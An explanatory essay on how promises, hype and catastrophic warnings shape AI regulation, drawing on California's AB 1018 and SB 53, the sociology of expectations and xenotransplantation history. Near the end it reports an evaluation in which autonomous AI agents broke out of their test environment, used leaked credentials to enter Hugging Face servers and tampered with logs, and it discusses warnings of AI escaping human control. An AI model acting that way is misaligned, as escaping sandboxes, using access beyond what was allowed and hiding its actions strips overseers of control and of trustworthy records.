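# How expectations about advanced AI shape regulatory priorities, and when they distort them

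## What it would mean for expectations to distort AI regulation

Lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) act partly on what they expect the technology to become. These expectations include promises of better medicine or faster growth and warnings of mass unemployment or machines that escape human control. There is good evidence that such expectations influence regulation. It is harder to determine whether they distort it by pulling effort away from problems that deserved it more.

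Two bills before the California legislature in September 2025 illustrate the question. Assembly Bill 1018 (AB 1018) covered software that scores or ranks people. Developers would have had to check their products for bias, and Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) gives the example of hiring tools that favour candidates of a certain race. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covered the largest general-purpose models, those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It required the biggest developers to publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill defined this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single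 incident. The definition lists three routes to such an incident, one of which is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

AB 1018 and SB 53 took up the same people's time. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1018 and chaired the committee that heard SB 53 on 11 September. The next day she postponed AB 1018 until 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

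The accounts from that week don't support the conclusion that fear of runaway models displaced concern about discrimination that was already happening. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office said in its *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) that the bill was paused to allow more talks with interested parties and the governor's office. According to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, the bill had more than 70 opponents, and the state's Judicial Council estimated its cost at up to $300 million a year. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley who audits algorithms, regretted that the bill "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time", but she pointed to corporate pressure as the cause, and neither she nor the others cited here blamed SB 53.

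One kind of law also does not rule out the other. In the same weeks, the legislature passed SB 7, on automated decisions in the workplace, which Newsom vetoed. He signed a revived version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists it beside two new laws on independent audits of AI. AB 1018 also came back, but GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) shows it still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 August, a day before the session closed. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) does not include it among the main AI bills passed.

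Legislative time is scarce. In *Punching In*, Marr (2026) described a 29 May deadline for bills to pass one chamber. Yet legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of that session, so time for the weeks of bargaining before a vote is probably scarcer than time for the vote itself.

### The basic terms

A *regulatory priority* is whatever a legislature or agency spends its limited time, staff, money and legal powers on. A speech about a risk does not make it a priority unless some of those resources are then spent on it. Limits on these resources can decide whether a bill becomes law. In a message included in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom rejected a fund for removing PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, from water supplies, partly because a new programme without clear funding "would divert limited available staff resources".

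A *promissory expectation* is a public claim about what a technology will do, made to win money, attention or favourable rules before the result exists. Brown and Michael (2003) argued in *A Sociology of Expectations* that such claims matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has demonstrated its practical value and its backers must keep investment coming. The claim may turn out true, and the people who make it may half doubt it. For *Beyond the hype*, De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 scientists, clinicians and others who work on AI and robotics in health care. The interviewees were sceptical of inflated expectations but helped to spread them because such expectations attract investment. De Togni and colleagues call expectations *performative*, meaning that a statement about the future changes what people do now, and so changes the future.

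*Hype* is a collective rise in expectations beyond what current evidence supports. Some researchers use the word more broadly. The Expectations Network, a research group founded in 2002, compares early hypes with "eventual outcomes", which is possible only once the outcomes are known. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a harder case, deep hype, in which the promises reach so far into an undefined future that almost nobody can check them today. That also makes it difficult to show that they exceed the evidence. The paper applies the label to artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can, and treats its feasibility as unproven. The evidence on what AI can do has changed a great deal since that judgment was made in 2025, which is why any claim that an expectation is hype needs a date.

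*Catastrophic framing* means presenting a technology mainly in terms of the severe or irreversible harm it may cause in future. The committee's analysis of SB 53 opens this way, by citing "potential catastrophic harms that many experts have warned of". The term applies whether or not the warnings are sound.

*Distortion* is a shift in priorities away from what the evidence available at the time would have supported. Even an alarming warning is a correction if it moves a legislature towards that evidence, and a reassuring promise can distort priorities by leading a legislature to ignore a well-supported risk. Critics of AI policy most often have in mind *crowding out*, where attention to one risk reduces attention to another. Some of the people De Togni and colleagues interviewed believed they had seen something like it. They said that high expectations of future AI can sideline the ethical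 problems of tools already in use, and one data scientist blamed hype for a "tremendous amount of poorly designed systems" with gender and racial biases. This testimony is a reason to look for the same effect among regulators, but it isn't evidence of it there, because it concerns developers and hospitals and comes from a small sample recruited through personal contacts.

### Why every early rule rests on an expectation

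In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why regulators cannot simply wait for the facts. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, but they usually don't. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

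The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that little is known at first about a young technology's effects because the technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up. Those same steps make the technology hard to change later, since by then businesses and public services depend on it.

The California bills fit the two halves of the dilemma fairly well. Evidence of bias in hiring software was about ten years old. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025) recounts how Amazon decided in 2015 not to automate its hiring after finding that its system, trained on ten years of résumés mostly from men, was excluding women. By 2025, however, hospitals, insurers, employers and courts were using automated tools, and several of these users opposed AB 1018. The Judicial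 Council warned that the burden of compliance might force courts to give up their pretrial risk assessment tools. SB 53 covered only a handful of companies and mainly required disclosure. An earlier version had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, based more on warnings than on recorded injuries. The bill against the better-documented harm was also more expensive to comply with, which could explain the bills' different fates even if fear of advanced AI did not displace concern about fairness.

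The dilemma means that every early rule rests on some expectation, because a legislature that acts before the effects are visible has to assume which systems will cause harm, and how. SB 53, for example, uses a *compute threshold*, a legal line based on how much computation went into training a model. Its threshold of 10^26 operations reflects a guess that the models worth watching are those trained with a lot of computation. A *forecast-anchored rule* is one whose scope, timing or trigger depends in this way on a particular forecast of capability. Declining to legislate also rests on a forecast that harm will come slowly enough for someone to correct it later.

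Even AB 1018 relied on guesses, some of them about the present. California's Department of Technology had concluded in May 2025 that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, yet legislative staff thought the bill might cost state agencies, local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. It is hard to believe both, as Bauer-Kahan noticed when she said the cost estimates surprised her. Because regulation has to rely on some expectations, it makes sense to ask how well the evidence supported them.

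### Three tests for distortion

To show that an expectation distorted AI regulation, a critic has to show that it changed a regulatory priority, that the change went beyond what the evidence supported at the time, and that it caused some harm or loss.

Judging whether an expectation changed a priority requires some idea of what the legislature would have done otherwise. SB 53 very probably would not exist without experts' warnings of catastrophes. Its predecessor, SB 1047 of 2024, was meant to prevent those catastrophes. Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, and SB 53 put that group's report into law. The available record does not support the claim that SB 53 displaced AB 1018. AB 1018 stalled in the month SB 53 became law, but showing displacement would require a link between the two, such as a negotiator who gave up AB 1018 to save SB 53.

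**Did the change go beyond the evidence of the time?** Hindsight alone cannot settle this, though people usually rely on it. Suppose one group put the chance of a disaster at 10% and another put it at 1%. If no disaster happened, that would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90), because both groups thought that outcome likely. A disaster would favour the higher estimate by a factor of ten, but it still would not show that the evidence had supported that estimate, since people can be right for bad reasons. And if a warning leads to a rule that prevents the harm, the record looks just like that of a false alarm.

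Hindsight is more useful when there are many cases. If 30 independent warnings each had a true probability of 10%, the chance that none of them came true would be about 4%; at 1% each, it would be about 74%. But few fields have 30 comparable warnings. For a single technology, the forecasts, test results and expert disagreements recorded by the date of the decision are better evidence than hindsight.

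**Did it do harm?** An expectation can change a priority without good grounds and still do little damage, if the effort it attracts is additional or the effort it displaces was achieving little. SB 53 gives most of its new work to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The attorney general, other public prosecutors and the Civil Rights Department would have enforced AB 1018. Only the attorney general's office has a role under both, so it seems unlikely that either law would have taken many staff from the other. Raji in any case doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce AB 1018.

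### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 100 staff, each of whom prevents one unit of present harm a year, say by investigating biased hiring tools. It could move 40 of them for a year to work that would prevent a future harm of 1,000 units. That harm has a probability *p* of occurring if nobody acts.

If the 40 staff move, they will no longer prevent 40 units of present harm. The expected gain is 1,000 × *p* units, so the move is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 4%. At 1%, the expected gain is 10 units and the staff should stay where they are. At 10%, it is 100 units and they should move. An expectation that raises the agency's estimate from 1% to 10% therefore reverses its priority, and whether this is a distortion depends entirely on whether the evidence supports 10%.

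| Probability the evidence supports | Probability the agency acts on | What the agency does | Expected loss against the better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | Moves 40 staff | 30 units |
| 5% | 10% | Moves 40 staff | None |
| 10% | 10% | Moves 40 staff | None |
| 10% | 1% | Leaves them in place | 60 units |

If the evidence supports 5%, a campaign that doubles the figure to 10% exaggerates but does not distort the decision, because the agency should have moved the staff anyway. The largest loss in the table comes from an agency whose figure is too low, which could happen if developers promise that they have the problem under control.

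The 4% threshold is sensitive to its inputs. If the 40 staff would succeed only half the time, it rises to 8%. If they have to stay on the new task for five years to have the same effect, they give up 200 units and the threshold is 20%. If the future harm is 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%. Catastrophic framing gets much of its force from this last case, because an advocate who cannot show that a disaster is likely can still argue for action by claiming that the harm would be larger. The claimed size of the harm therefore needs support just as the probability does. At a threshold of 0.4%, the agency would also have to distinguish a probability of 0.2% from one of 0.6%, and it is hard to see what evidence would let anyone do that for an event without precedent.

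Real evidence also tends to support a range of estimates. If that range runs from 1% to 10%, it includes the 4% threshold, and both moving the staff and leaving them in place are consistent with the evidence. Many disputes about AI policy are probably of this kind. The example also measures harm to rejected job applicants and disaster victims in the same units, which requires a moral judgment that forecasts cannot settle.

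### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all three tests. Theories of expectation describe how a promise or a warning could change a priority, but not whether it did in a given case. Histories of earlier technologies, such as nanotechnology, allow a comparison between what people forecast, what they knew at the time and what happened, though historians tend to pick memorable cases. Strategy papers and drafting records, such as those for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, show which expectations reached officials and sometimes which clauses followed. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. They can test whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, but the participants are rarely legislators. Counts of bills and hearings show where legislative effort went, but not why. The record of AI rules already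 in force shows what happens to a rule based on a forecast when the forecast fails. Decision analysis, of which the staffing example is a very simple case, can identify which rules lose least when a forecast is wrong, if someone supplies defensible numbers.

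## How a promise about a technology becomes a demand on policymakers

Scholars in the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examine how statements about the future affect the present, including who acts on a forecast and how, whether or not it comes true. Most of their cases come from biotechnology and nanotechnology, and much of the basic work appeared between 1993 and 2013. They describe how a hopeful claim that commits nobody to anything can become, a few years later, something a ministry feels obliged to act on.

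### From a label to a requirement

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of innovation, traced one such change in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and blocks others. Engineers use membranes to take salt out of seawater, clean the blood of kidney patients and separate gases. These uses have different customers, and a specialist in one had little reason to follow the others. Then people began to speak of "membrane technology" as a single field with a great future.

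At that point the membrane field was mostly a phrase, but other people had to respond to it. Companies had to decide whether membranes threatened their existing processes, and research funders had to decide whether to back them. Those who declined might have to defend that choice later. As researchers, companies and funders took positions, an agenda of problems to solve formed around the promise, along with programmes and meetings that carried its name. The promise then became a requirement. If membranes were going to transform an industry, they had to reach a certain performance, and people who had accepted money on that understanding had to deliver it. By then the field existed, largely because so many people had acted as if it already did.

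Van Lente calls this the promise-requirement cycle because it repeats. Funders measure results against the requirements, and promoters then renew the promise, scale it back or drop it. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly (2010) describes a further step, in which the requirement becomes a necessity and alternatives can no longer compete. His example is genetically modified crops, which he thinks left little room in agricultural research for ecological farming methods. He admits that nobody can be sure which path would have been more efficient.

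A promise about a technology can become a demand on policymakers without anyone being fooled. Suppose a ministry thinks a new technology has a one in five chance of succeeding. A research programme would cost €10 million, but if the technology succeeded, not having a programme would cost the country €100 million. The expected loss from staying out is €20 million, so the ministry should fund the programme. Other governments can reason the same way, and each new programme makes staying out look riskier. The number of governments acting on a promise is therefore poor evidence of how many officials believe it. De Togni and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and clinicians who similarly helped to spread inflated expectations that they doubted.

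### A committee built around whole organs

Regulators play a larger part in the history of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. In the early 1990s, new ways of altering animals' genes made it seem possible to disguise pig organs from the human immune system, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael later asked researchers, surgeons, patients and regulators what they had expected. A member of the government body that oversaw the field recalled that whole-organ transplants "did seem to be just round the corner".

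That belief affected who sat on the committee. It included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, although implanting animal cells in the brain was another possible use of the technology. The regulator had committed its limited expertise to whole organs before anyone knew which use would work.

The promise also affected what the regulators would permit. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) reports that the experiments on primates were among the most severe that British law allowed, and that hopes of large future benefits were used to justify them. If a committee weighs harm against expected benefit and puts the probability of success at 50% when the evidence supports 5%, it will accept up to ten times as much immediate harm to the animals as it should.

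It is less clear whether the British regulators made this mistake. One committee member said that the potential benefits were "grossly overestimated". But another, a kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology, said that he and many colleagues "did not realise it was going to be a long haul". A commercial researcher explained that people had expected one violent early form of rejection to be the main obstacle, but further immune barriers remained after they overcame it. If most experts shared the error, the committee was following the evidence it had. The end of the programme provides a better argument for distortion. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the British firm involved, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. If the regulators never saw those findings, they were acting on incomplete evidence.

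### How people use old disappointments

All of this testimony comes from people looking back after the field collapsed, which probably makes the old optimism look more foolish than it was. Brown and Michael built their analysis around this problem, using "retrospecting prospects" to mean remembering how the future once looked and "prospecting retrospects" to mean using that memory to argue about the future now.

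The interviewees drew different lessons from the failure of xenotransplantation. A leading researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, known for its work on cloning, predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls", because researchers were again exaggerating to raise money. The kidney surgeon had lived through the same disappointment but still expected stem cells to move quickly. He thought pig kidneys had failed because putting one in a human being was "an unnatural thing to do", an objection that did not apply to stem cells. An expert who tells a legislature that AI is like nuclear power or the internet is likewise making an argument about what to do now, and the legislature has to check whether the comparison holds.

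Brown is more concerned with who bears the loss when hopes fail. Promoters can move to a newer field, while patients and the public are left with the loss. Iceland's government pressed for citizens to be able to buy shares in deCODE, a company that planned to use the population's genetic data. After the stock market listing, the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value. A man in a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease suggested that researchers keep announcements to the medical journals until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

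Brown's proposal would also help policymakers. He draws on van Lente's finding that promoters defend a promise harder as problems mount, because admitting doubt could lose them support. Eventually the effort becomes too great and expectations collapse suddenly. Without the proposal, an official who relies on public statements may see confidence rise until shortly before the collapse.

### Urgent and inevitable

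Joly explains why a promise so often reaches government as a demand for immediate action. A promoter has to link the technology to a recognised problem and find credible people to vouch for it. When the technology needs public money, new standards or changes in the law, the promoter also has to convince a wide audience, including officials who cannot judge the science. Joly finds two common ways of doing this.

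One is to claim urgency, usually by describing a race in which latecomers get nothing. The other, which he calls "naturalization", is to present technical progress as if it followed a law of nature. Moore's law is the best-known case. It began as a forecast of how quickly the number of components on a computer chip would grow. Chip makers then used it as a timetable, so it came true partly because they worked to meet it.

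Promoters can present a technology as both inevitable and urgent by saying that it will arrive regardless, but that whether it arrives in their country first depends on what the government does this year. Without the second claim, policymakers would have little reason to hurry. Together, the two claims make refusal look both pointless and harmful. Policymakers are then left to decide only how fast to proceed, and not whether the country wants the technology or in what form.

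An expert group led by Esko Aho, a former prime minister of Finland, came close to this pattern in its 2006 report to the European Commission. Joly quotes the report's warning that Europeans' way of life was under threat and that leaders had to act on research and innovation "before it is too late". The group asked for action on regulation, standards, public procurement and intellectual property, and for "a culture which celebrates innovation". Politicians can also make such claims themselves. Researchers interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* say that those who create or profit from hype include politicians who present a new technology as part of an unavoidable future.

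Joly sees a conflict of roles when this happens, because the officials who promote a technology may also be responsible for protecting the public from it. The Icelandic government had put itself in that position. Objecting also becomes harder. In France, genetically modified maize was meant to help produce a treatment for children with cystic fibrosis, and its supporters accused opponents of holding up that treatment. It later emerged that the treatment could be made without modified plants.

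Promoters also tend to tell investors and patent offices that a technology is a complete break with the past, but describe it as only a small extension of something familiar when people worry about safety. The difference matters to regulators because a technology that really is new may need rules that a familiar one does not. An agency can at least compare what a company tells it with what the company tells its shareholders.

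Joly's evidence is a set of examples, mostly promises that attracted a lot of attention. He does not compare them with promises made without claims of urgency or inevitability, some of which may have won support quietly. His examples show that such claims are common and give good reasons why they might work, but they don't show that a promise needs them to win support.

### Where legislators sit on the certainty trough

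In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed the "certainty trough", a pattern in which uncertainty about a technology is high among the people closest to its making and those furthest from it, and low among those in between. As Brown and Michael summarise it, the people who produce the knowledge are uncertain because they see what goes wrong in the laboratory. People who use the knowledge without producing it are more confident. Outsiders and competitors are also uncertain, often for moral, political or economic reasons.

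Brown shows that press releases replace the qualifications and alternative explanations usually found in scientific papers with talk of breakthroughs. One release from 2000, by the parent company of the gene-sequencing firm Celera Genomics, listed reasons why its expectations might prove wrong, including the uncertain value of some of its data. But it placed them below the main story, in a standard clause that protected the company against investor lawsuits under a 1995 American law. A legislative aide who read only the top of the release would have missed them.

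Most legislators are probably in the middle of the trough, where confidence is high, because they see demonstrations and summaries but rarely hear about failed experiments. Some of their advisers may be even more confident. For example, an official who runs an innovation programme knows the technology well enough to explain it and has a career that depends on its success, but does none of the research. A legislator who mainly hears from trade unions or civil rights groups could be at the sceptical outer end. An adviser on loan from a laboratory is probably the most cautious, at least in private.

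The interviews on xenotransplantation only partly support this model. As it predicts, the regulator who thought whole organs would soon be available was at some distance from the research. But the kidney surgeon was much closer and had also been too hopeful. Brown and Michael reply that scientists are doubtful as researchers but speak confidently as entrepreneurs seeking investment. That is plausible, but the model is hard to test if a scientist's role is inferred from how confident they sound. The role would have to be identified separately, for instance from who the audience was.

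Brown and Michael also found that the trough narrows over time, as problems become public and fewer people remain confident. A legislature that takes advice early will therefore tend to hear more certainty than one that asks the same people five years later. It could correct for this by asking witnesses for failed tests and unpublished results, which depend less on the witness's role than statements of confidence do.

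### Waiting games

An umbrella promise is a broad claim that covers many possible products, such as the claim that nanotechnology will transform medicine. Its breadth makes it useful in policy debates, since a minister can support it without choosing a product and no single failure refutes it. But the same breadth can discourage companies, because they need to know what customers will buy and can't learn that from an open-ended promise.

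A promise about a technology can lead to a waiting game, in which everyone endorses the promise but waits for someone else to invest first. This happened in organic electronics, which uses carbon-based materials in place of silicon, and in nanotechnology for drug delivery. Senior managers from GlaxoSmithKline and Schering signed a European vision paper on nanomedicine, but no large drug company joined the working group on drug delivery.

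Waiting can be better for a company even when investing now would be profitable. Suppose a company can spend €10 million on a product that has a 40% chance of finding a market worth €30 million and is otherwise worthless. Investing now has an expected profit of €2 million (0.4 × 30 − 10). If the company waits until it knows whether the market exists, it arrives late and the product is worth only €25 million, but it spends nothing if there is no market. Its expected profit is then €6 million (0.4 × (25 − 10)). But if companies can find out whether the market exists only after one of them launches a product, and every company makes this calculation, they could all wait indefinitely.

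More hype can break a deadlock in innovation. Bakker and Budde found in *Technological hype and disappointment* that excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells started an innovation race, though at the risk of later disappointment.

Regulators have some of the same reasons to wait. Writing a rule uses staff time that an agency cannot get back, and the agency cannot tell from an umbrella promise which products the rule should cover. Companies and regulators can also delay each other if companies want to know the safety standards before they build and the agency wants to see a product before it sets them. But when a company waits, most of the loss is its own, while a regulator's delay may leave other people to be harmed by the product. Regulators do not always wait, though. Britain had a committee for xenotransplantation years before anyone had a treatment to sell, perhaps because the promise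 was specific, as was the danger of animal diseases spreading to people.

Delay alone is not evidence of a waiting game. California's AB 1018 stalled over its cost and unfinished negotiations, even though its supporters knew which automated tools they wanted to cover. The research on waiting games was about companies, so applying it to regulators is a reasonable guess that needs evidence.

### Does hype follow a curve?

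Policymakers might hope to avoid these problems by working out which stage of hype a technology has reached. The consultancy Gartner sells a chart for this purpose, the hype cycle. In it, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", climb a "slope of enlightenment" and settle on a "plateau of productivity". (This trough is unrelated to MacKenzie's.) Gartner's *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) described internet telephony as a "long-time trough resident" that was moving up the slope as companies put it to use.

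Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors needed. They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot", and that how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted, for example those for a single project and those for the whole field. Three cases cannot show which pattern is most common, but they cast doubt on the idea that every technology follows the same curve.

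Another problem is circularity, which Brown and Michael found in their interviewees' stories of early optimism followed by disappointment. People treat high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, and then explain them by its youth. Gartner's chart has the same problem. If expectations fall, the technology has entered the trough, and if they stay low, it hasn't left yet. Without a date by which recovery should happen, a user cannot tell a technology that is about to recover from one that never will.

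Joly objects that if disappointment is a natural stage, nobody has to answer for the promises that led to it, and nobody learns much from their failure. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026), by contrast, describe hype as a structured practice and a business in its own right, in which consultants' charts and rankings guide decisions. Once a technology nears the market, these assessments can also hold companies to some of their claims. An inaccurate curve may still influence policy if officials delay a rule because they expect interest to fade, or keep funding a programme because they expect it to recover.

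### Why the theory cannot say which promises are true

The sociology of expectations explains why some claims about the future become influential. Both true and false promises can go from label to agenda to requirement, so becoming influential this way is not evidence of whether a promise was sound.

Brown goes further and argues that hype cannot be measured against a technology's real worth. Economists often distinguish expectations from "fundamentals", the underlying value that prices should reflect, but Brown argues that expectations help create that value, so there is no independent value to compare them with. This argument is strong for share prices, because a company that investors believe in can hire better staff and survive longer. It is weaker for physical claims. High expectations can attract funding for research into pig kidneys, but they do not stop a patient's immune system from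 attacking a transplanted one, and a regulator can ask what the test results support on a given date.

Brown relies on such a standard himself when he writes that regulators are sometimes misdirected towards concerns that are "in actual fact unrealistic and impracticable". This claim requires a way to tell realistic concerns from unrealistic ones, which his theory does not provide. Anyone who claims that priorities are distorted therefore needs evidence from outside the theory. Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin warned in 2004 that unrealistic hopes for medical biotechnology led to "distorted priorities", and Joly supported their warning with epidemiological findings that poverty and other social conditions help cause many common diseases.

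A critic of hype can easily misjudge a particular case. In 2003 the UK Department of Health promised £10 million for gene therapy research and suggested that treatments could be licensed within five to ten years. The announcement came soon after two patients in a French trial had developed leukaemia, and Brown noted strong criticism that it was too optimistic and distracted from basic health services. The European Commission licensed a gene therapy called Glybera in 2012, just within the ten years, but hardly any patients received it and its maker let the licence lapse in 2017.

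Xenotransplantation returned too, after most of Brown and Michael's interviewees had given up on it for the foreseeable future. Surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a living patient a gene-edited pig heart in 2022, and surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital gave another a pig kidney in 2024. Both patients died within about two months. The company that had expected clinical trials in 1996 was far too optimistic, but a regulator who stopped work on xenotransplantation in 2003 would have needed to resume it.

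## Whether warnings of catastrophe work like promises

The sociology of expectations grew out of studies of hopeful claims, such as the promise of pig kidneys for transplant patients. Some scholars think it explains warnings about AI just as well. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control. They call such warnings "highly performative" and liken them to hype.

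### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that warnings are a form of promise has four premises:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could escape human control is also claiming that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
2. That claim raises the standing of the companies that build it.
3. The warning implies that time is short, which presses officials to act before they can check it.
4. Promises influence policy in the same ways.

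If all four hold, a warning can pull priorities away from the evidence just as a promise can.

The link between danger and power holds for loss of control, since a weak system could not take over anything, but it doesn't hold for every warning about AI. A biased hiring tool, for example, does harm because it works badly.

Alarm about an AI model can raise its developer's standing. The Irish Times (2026) reported that in April 2026 the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the cyber risks of Anthropic's latest model. The meeting would have done more to persuade bankers that the model was powerful than most advertisements could. But the report appeared in an editorial that called self-regulation "a dangerous myth", so the same alarm also led to a demand for rules.

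Promises and warnings can both create urgency, but a promoter usually wants the government to speed a technology up, while a person who warns about it usually wants to slow it down. Both can ask for speed when the warning is that a rival country will develop the technology first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to be spreading the story of a race to superintelligence, and that AI itself could "win" such a race if the superpowers do not cooperate.

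Promoters also like to present a technology as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for this claim in manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. They concluded that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined. The paper's own summaries of MIRI and DAIR fit this conclusion poorly. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, and DAIR wants people to refuse harmful systems. Both positions seem to assume that people can change AI's path.

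A warning that someone makes for gain can be a promissory expectation. That is a reason to check it as carefully as any other promise, but not to disbelieve it.

### Why bleak stories about AI spread

In 2017 a Swiss pupil of about 16 told the sociologist Marc Audétat that machines would soon make everything he was learning useless. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) connects that belief to a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. A news headline soon presented that risk as a certainty, announcing that "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". Banks and consultancies followed with larger figures, and governments came under pressure to produce AI strategies.

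Audétat's explanation begins with the promises of the late 1990s and 2000s, such as cures for cancer and an end to ageing, which eventually became too optimistic to be credible. Promoters were also competing for a fixed amount of public attention, and stories of disruption were more striking and easier to believe. These stories did not put investors off either, because a forecast that software will replace half the workforce implies that the software will be worth a great deal.

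The evidence for this is thin. Audétat contrasts the Oxford study with a 2014 Pew Research Center survey that got almost no coverage, in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses. But he suggests that the survey got little attention because it had no striking figure, so the Oxford study may have spread more because of its number than its pessimism. His cases are also about jobs, and warnings of extinction may spread differently.

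He says that the excitement ended almost overnight in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica scandal revealed the misuse of personal data in politics. If he is right about the timing, attention shifted from imagined harms to actual ones, the reverse of what critics of catastrophic framing fear.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word *criti-hype* in 2021. It means criticism that needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks, as *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains.

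The paper's example is emotion AI, software that companies claim can tell what people are feeling. If campaigners persuade a legislature to ban the police from using it on protesters because it would expose their feelings, employers can still use it on job applicants. The ban also lends support to the companies' claim that the software works, which may help them sell it wherever the ban does not apply. A better campaign would start from the evidence that the software cannot do what the companies claim.

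Vinsel has since applied the idea to AI catastrophe in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he also complains that scholars who say they care about technological harm keep choosing to study hyped technologies that are not yet widely used.

The charge is fair if the critic took the technology's power on trust, but by 2026 there was independent evidence of some of that power. During an evaluation, autonomous AI agents broke out of their test environment, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to calling this "rogue agency" and thinks that such metaphors mislead lawmakers, but does not dispute the break-in. Someone who cites it is not repeating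 a sales pitch. Warnings of human extinction go far beyond a break-in, though, and depend much more on reasoning than on anything that has happened.

### "If and then"

An older objection concerns the reasoning itself. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who debated nanotechnology and human enhancement. He noticed that they began with a mere possibility ("if we could conquer ageing"), moved to a consequence that demanded attention now ("then anyone who opposes the research is complicit in murder"), and ended up treating the possibility as fact. He blamed enthusiasts and opponents equally, because opponents who argue about a remote future also make it look real.

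In one of his examples, such a step rested on two data points. Paralysed patients using brain–computer interfaces could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, a "similar rate of progress" might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. If the speed had risen by the same amount each year, it would have reached about 170 bits a minute by then. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have reached 1.4 million. Natural speech, at eight bits a letter, is somewhere around 6,000 bits a minute, so the same two data points could support a forecast far below it or far above it.

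The forecast still turned out to be fairly close. In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann had doubted that any existing trend led towards speech-like communication of thought, and he was partly right, since these implants decode attempts to speak rather than thoughts. But an ethicist who ignored the forecast would have been unprepared for them.

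Nordmann worried mainly that, because "ethical concern is a scarce resource", people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies already changing their lives. Hansson agrees in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic scenarios can do harm in applied ethics if they divert attention from urgent problems.

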